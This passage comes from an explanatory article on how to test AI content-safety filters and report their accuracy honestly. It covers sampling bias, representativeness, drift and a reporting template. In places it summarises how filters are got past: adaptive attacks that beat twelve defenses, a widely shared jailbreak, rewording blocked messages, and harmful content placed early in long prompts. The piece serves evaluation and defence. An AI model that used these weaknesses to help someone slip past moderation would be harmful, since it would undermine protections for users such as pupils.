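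The calculation can't establish how likely any of this is, so the tester has to compare the tipping point with differences that researchers have measured elsewhere. In Metrick and Wang's election survey, Democratic voters had about 1.7 times the odds of Republican voters of appearing in the sample. That is below the tipping point of 2.25, but about equal to the tipping point after allowing for chance. The fourfold difference between human-written and generated self-harm queries in Rashid and colleagues' tests is well above both, although some of the generated queries may have been harmless.

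The gap is even larger in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), where the largest Qwen3Guard model was wrong on 9% of 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 66% of 145 new ones. The paper suggests that the filter had become too closely fitted to public benchmarks, but the new prompts may simply have been harder. Elsewhere, the paper credits the same filter with "generalizable safety concepts" because its accuracy varied by only one point across seven prompt styles, but a filter can be equally accurate across styles and still do badly on new prompts.

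Given differences this large, a claim of 80% recall leaves little room for error if it fails when the filter misses deployed messages twice as often as tested ones. The operator shouldn't make that claim without labels from the product's traffic. A claim of at least 50% would be safer, since the filter would have to miss deployed messages five times as often before the claim failed. The operator should set the requirement and the range of differences to consider before seeing the results, to avoid choosing a requirement that the filter happens to pass.

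The same method works for false positives. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless test messages and the operator's limit is 2%. The true rate would reach 2% if wrongly flagged messages were about half as likely to enter the dataset as other harmless ones. The publishers in the earlier example removed 60 of 100 wrongly flagged conversations, which would have distorted the rate more than that.

### Do filter tests need representative data?

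Kawano and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems on probability samples, because otherwise a rate depends on assumptions that the labels can't confirm. Many survey statisticians would agree.

By contrast, *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) argues that in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, researchers who want to understand how something works are often better off with samples that don't mirror the population. For example, researchers testing whether a drug works differently at different ages would learn more from equal numbers of people in each age group than from a random sample with very few 90-year-olds. Laboratory scientists also learn about disease from mice without sampling them at random.

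Most of the published commentaries agreed with Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch. In their 2013 reply, *When it comes to scientific inference*, they wrote that one commentator, Elwood, had summed up their view. Elwood wrote that the concept of external validity (how far results apply beyond a study) in a white paper on the U.S. National Children's Study "confuses statistical inference with scientific inference". Statistical inference here means estimating something about a population from a sample, while scientific inference means working out causes.

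Other epidemiologists objected that unrepresentative samples can also mislead researchers about causes. In a large American study of volunteers, heavy drinkers seemed to have a lower risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may be unusually healthy in other ways. In *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys*, Rothman, Hatch and colleagues (2016) accepted that selection can bias studies that recruit online, but denied that unrepresentativeness was the underlying problem.

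*Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) argues that Rothman and colleagues conflated two purposes of sampling. A sample that matches the population is good for estimating an effect in that population, while a sample with many rare cases is better for learning how the effect changes with other factors. The second kind of sample can also be used to estimate the effect in the population, but only if researchers know how common those factors are in it.

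Lek and colleagues placed the harmful part of a prompt at different points among varying amounts of harmless filler. Several filters did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt. The researchers were studying how position affects a filter, so the prompts didn't need to resemble real traffic. But to estimate how many harmful messages its filter will miss, a school would also need to know how often pupils send long messages with the harmful part near the start.

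Even a test of how a filter works needs some variety in its sample. Sikorski and colleagues argue that a sample needs to match the population only on factors that could change the effect under study. If position matters more in Spanish than in English, an English-only test would mislead a school with Spanish-speaking pupils. The time of day when pupils wrote their messages probably wouldn't matter.

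### Why attackers need a different kind of claim

A product's ordinary users in a given month form a population, and a company can sample their messages. Messages from determined attackers don't have as fixed a distribution, because attackers notice what the filter blocks and try something else. Even a perfect random sample of last month's attacks could be a poor guide to next month's.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defenses by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, though most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original figures may have been correct for the attacks the developers tried.

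If a filter misses 2% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better, but one who repeats the same failed trick would do worse. A recall of 98% could therefore be accurate for individual messages and still mislead readers about how well the filter stops a determined person.

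A claim about how a filter handles attackers should describe how people searched for ways past it. For example, a company could report that ten testers who could see the filter's verdicts spent 200 hours on it and found three ways past it. Readers can see from this how hard the testers tried, although it isn't an error rate.

Some attackers can be counted like ordinary users because they copy prompts already in circulation, as the 211 WildChat users with the same jailbreak did. A company can sample such attempts from a month's log and estimate the filter's recall for that month, but the estimate covers only tricks that people already know. There is also no sharp line between attackers and ordinary users, since a pupil who rewords a blocked request once behaves a little like an attacker. A company can report the rate for its traffic and the results of its search for failures separately instead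 of averaging them.

### How a claim goes out of date

A correct estimate of a filter's performance in March becomes a weaker guide to later traffic as the users, the product or the policy changes. OpenAI writes that it often launches a model with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. It can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. Recall measured in launch week may therefore be based on a policy that has since changed.

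A filter's score can also depend on other parts of the system. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model reviews. If the first stage forwards 90% of harmful messages and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Replacing the first stage changes the traffic that reaches the second, so the second stage's old score may no longer apply even if that stage is unchanged.

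The filter can also change the messages it receives. Suppose pupils send 1,000 harmful messages in a week and the filter blocks 900. The pupils reword a third of the blocked messages and send them again, and the filter blocks half of those.

| | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Reworded messages | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
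| Total | 1,300 | 1,050 | 250 | 81% |

The filter misses two and a half times as many messages as one would expect from a test on first attempts. A shadow deployment would not show this, because nobody rewords a message that the product hasn't blocked.

Blocking can also drive people away. If half the harmful messages disappeared because their senders left, prevalence in the earlier example would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the filter's precision would fall from 8% to about 4%, even though fewer harmful messages would get through.

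Test sets also go out of date. OpenAI plans to stop publishing results on one older set of harmful requests because its recent models get nearly everything right. It describes the conversations in the replacement set as more representative of production, but also deliberately more challenging. When the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was tested as a chatbot, 99.1% of its replies to requests about nonviolent wrongdoing were acceptable on the old set and 67.4% on the new one. Although the new conversations may look more like real ones, neither figure measures how often the model's replies would be acceptable in production.

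An operator should retest a filter after any change to its threshold, its policy, the underlying model, the languages the product supports or the groups it serves. Regular checks can catch less obvious changes. With a random sample of 2,000 harmless messages each month, the operator would detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% about three times in four.

### A reporting template

Published tests omit much of the information a reader needs. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on proportions such as pass rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 34% spelled out their limitations. The researchers recommend calling such results "observed frequencies" or "sample proportions", because the word "probability" encourages readers to apply them too widely.

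The template below uses the 1,000 harmful demo messages from the earlier weighting example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target traffic | Harmful messages that pupils aged 11 to 16 typed in English into the homework helper in March 2026 |
| Frame | First messages in conversations with a free public demo in 2023 |
| Selection | Visitors chose to use the demo; the company tested all 1,000 messages labeled harmful |
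| Labeling | Two people, using the second version of the company's harm policy |
| Number of users | Unknown, so the intervals below may be too narrow |
| Weights | By topic, using school counselors' estimates: 40% self-harm, 30% violence, 30% sexual content |
| Empty groups | Requests spread over several messages, about a fifth of harmful traffic |
| Result and intervals | Recall of 67.5% (61% to 74%) on the kinds of message tested; 49% to 79% including the empty group |
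| Tipping point | Recall on the tested kinds would fall to 50% if, within each topic, caught messages were 2.5 times as likely to be in the dataset as missed ones |
| Date | Test run in June 2026 on version 3 of the filter; repeat after any change to the filter, policy or user group |

Before filling in the template, the company might have advertised the unweighted result:

> "Our filter catches 90% of harmful messages and generalizes to real students."

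The evidence supports a much narrower statement:

> "In June 2026, version 3 of our filter caught 67.5% of harmful messages from a public demo, weighted by topic to resemble our pupils' messages. If messages on the same topic are equally hard to catch in both places, the filter's recall on our pupils' harmful messages in March was probably between 49% and 79%. The range is wide partly because the test included no requests spread over several messages. Nobody has yet compared the demo messages with our pupils' own."
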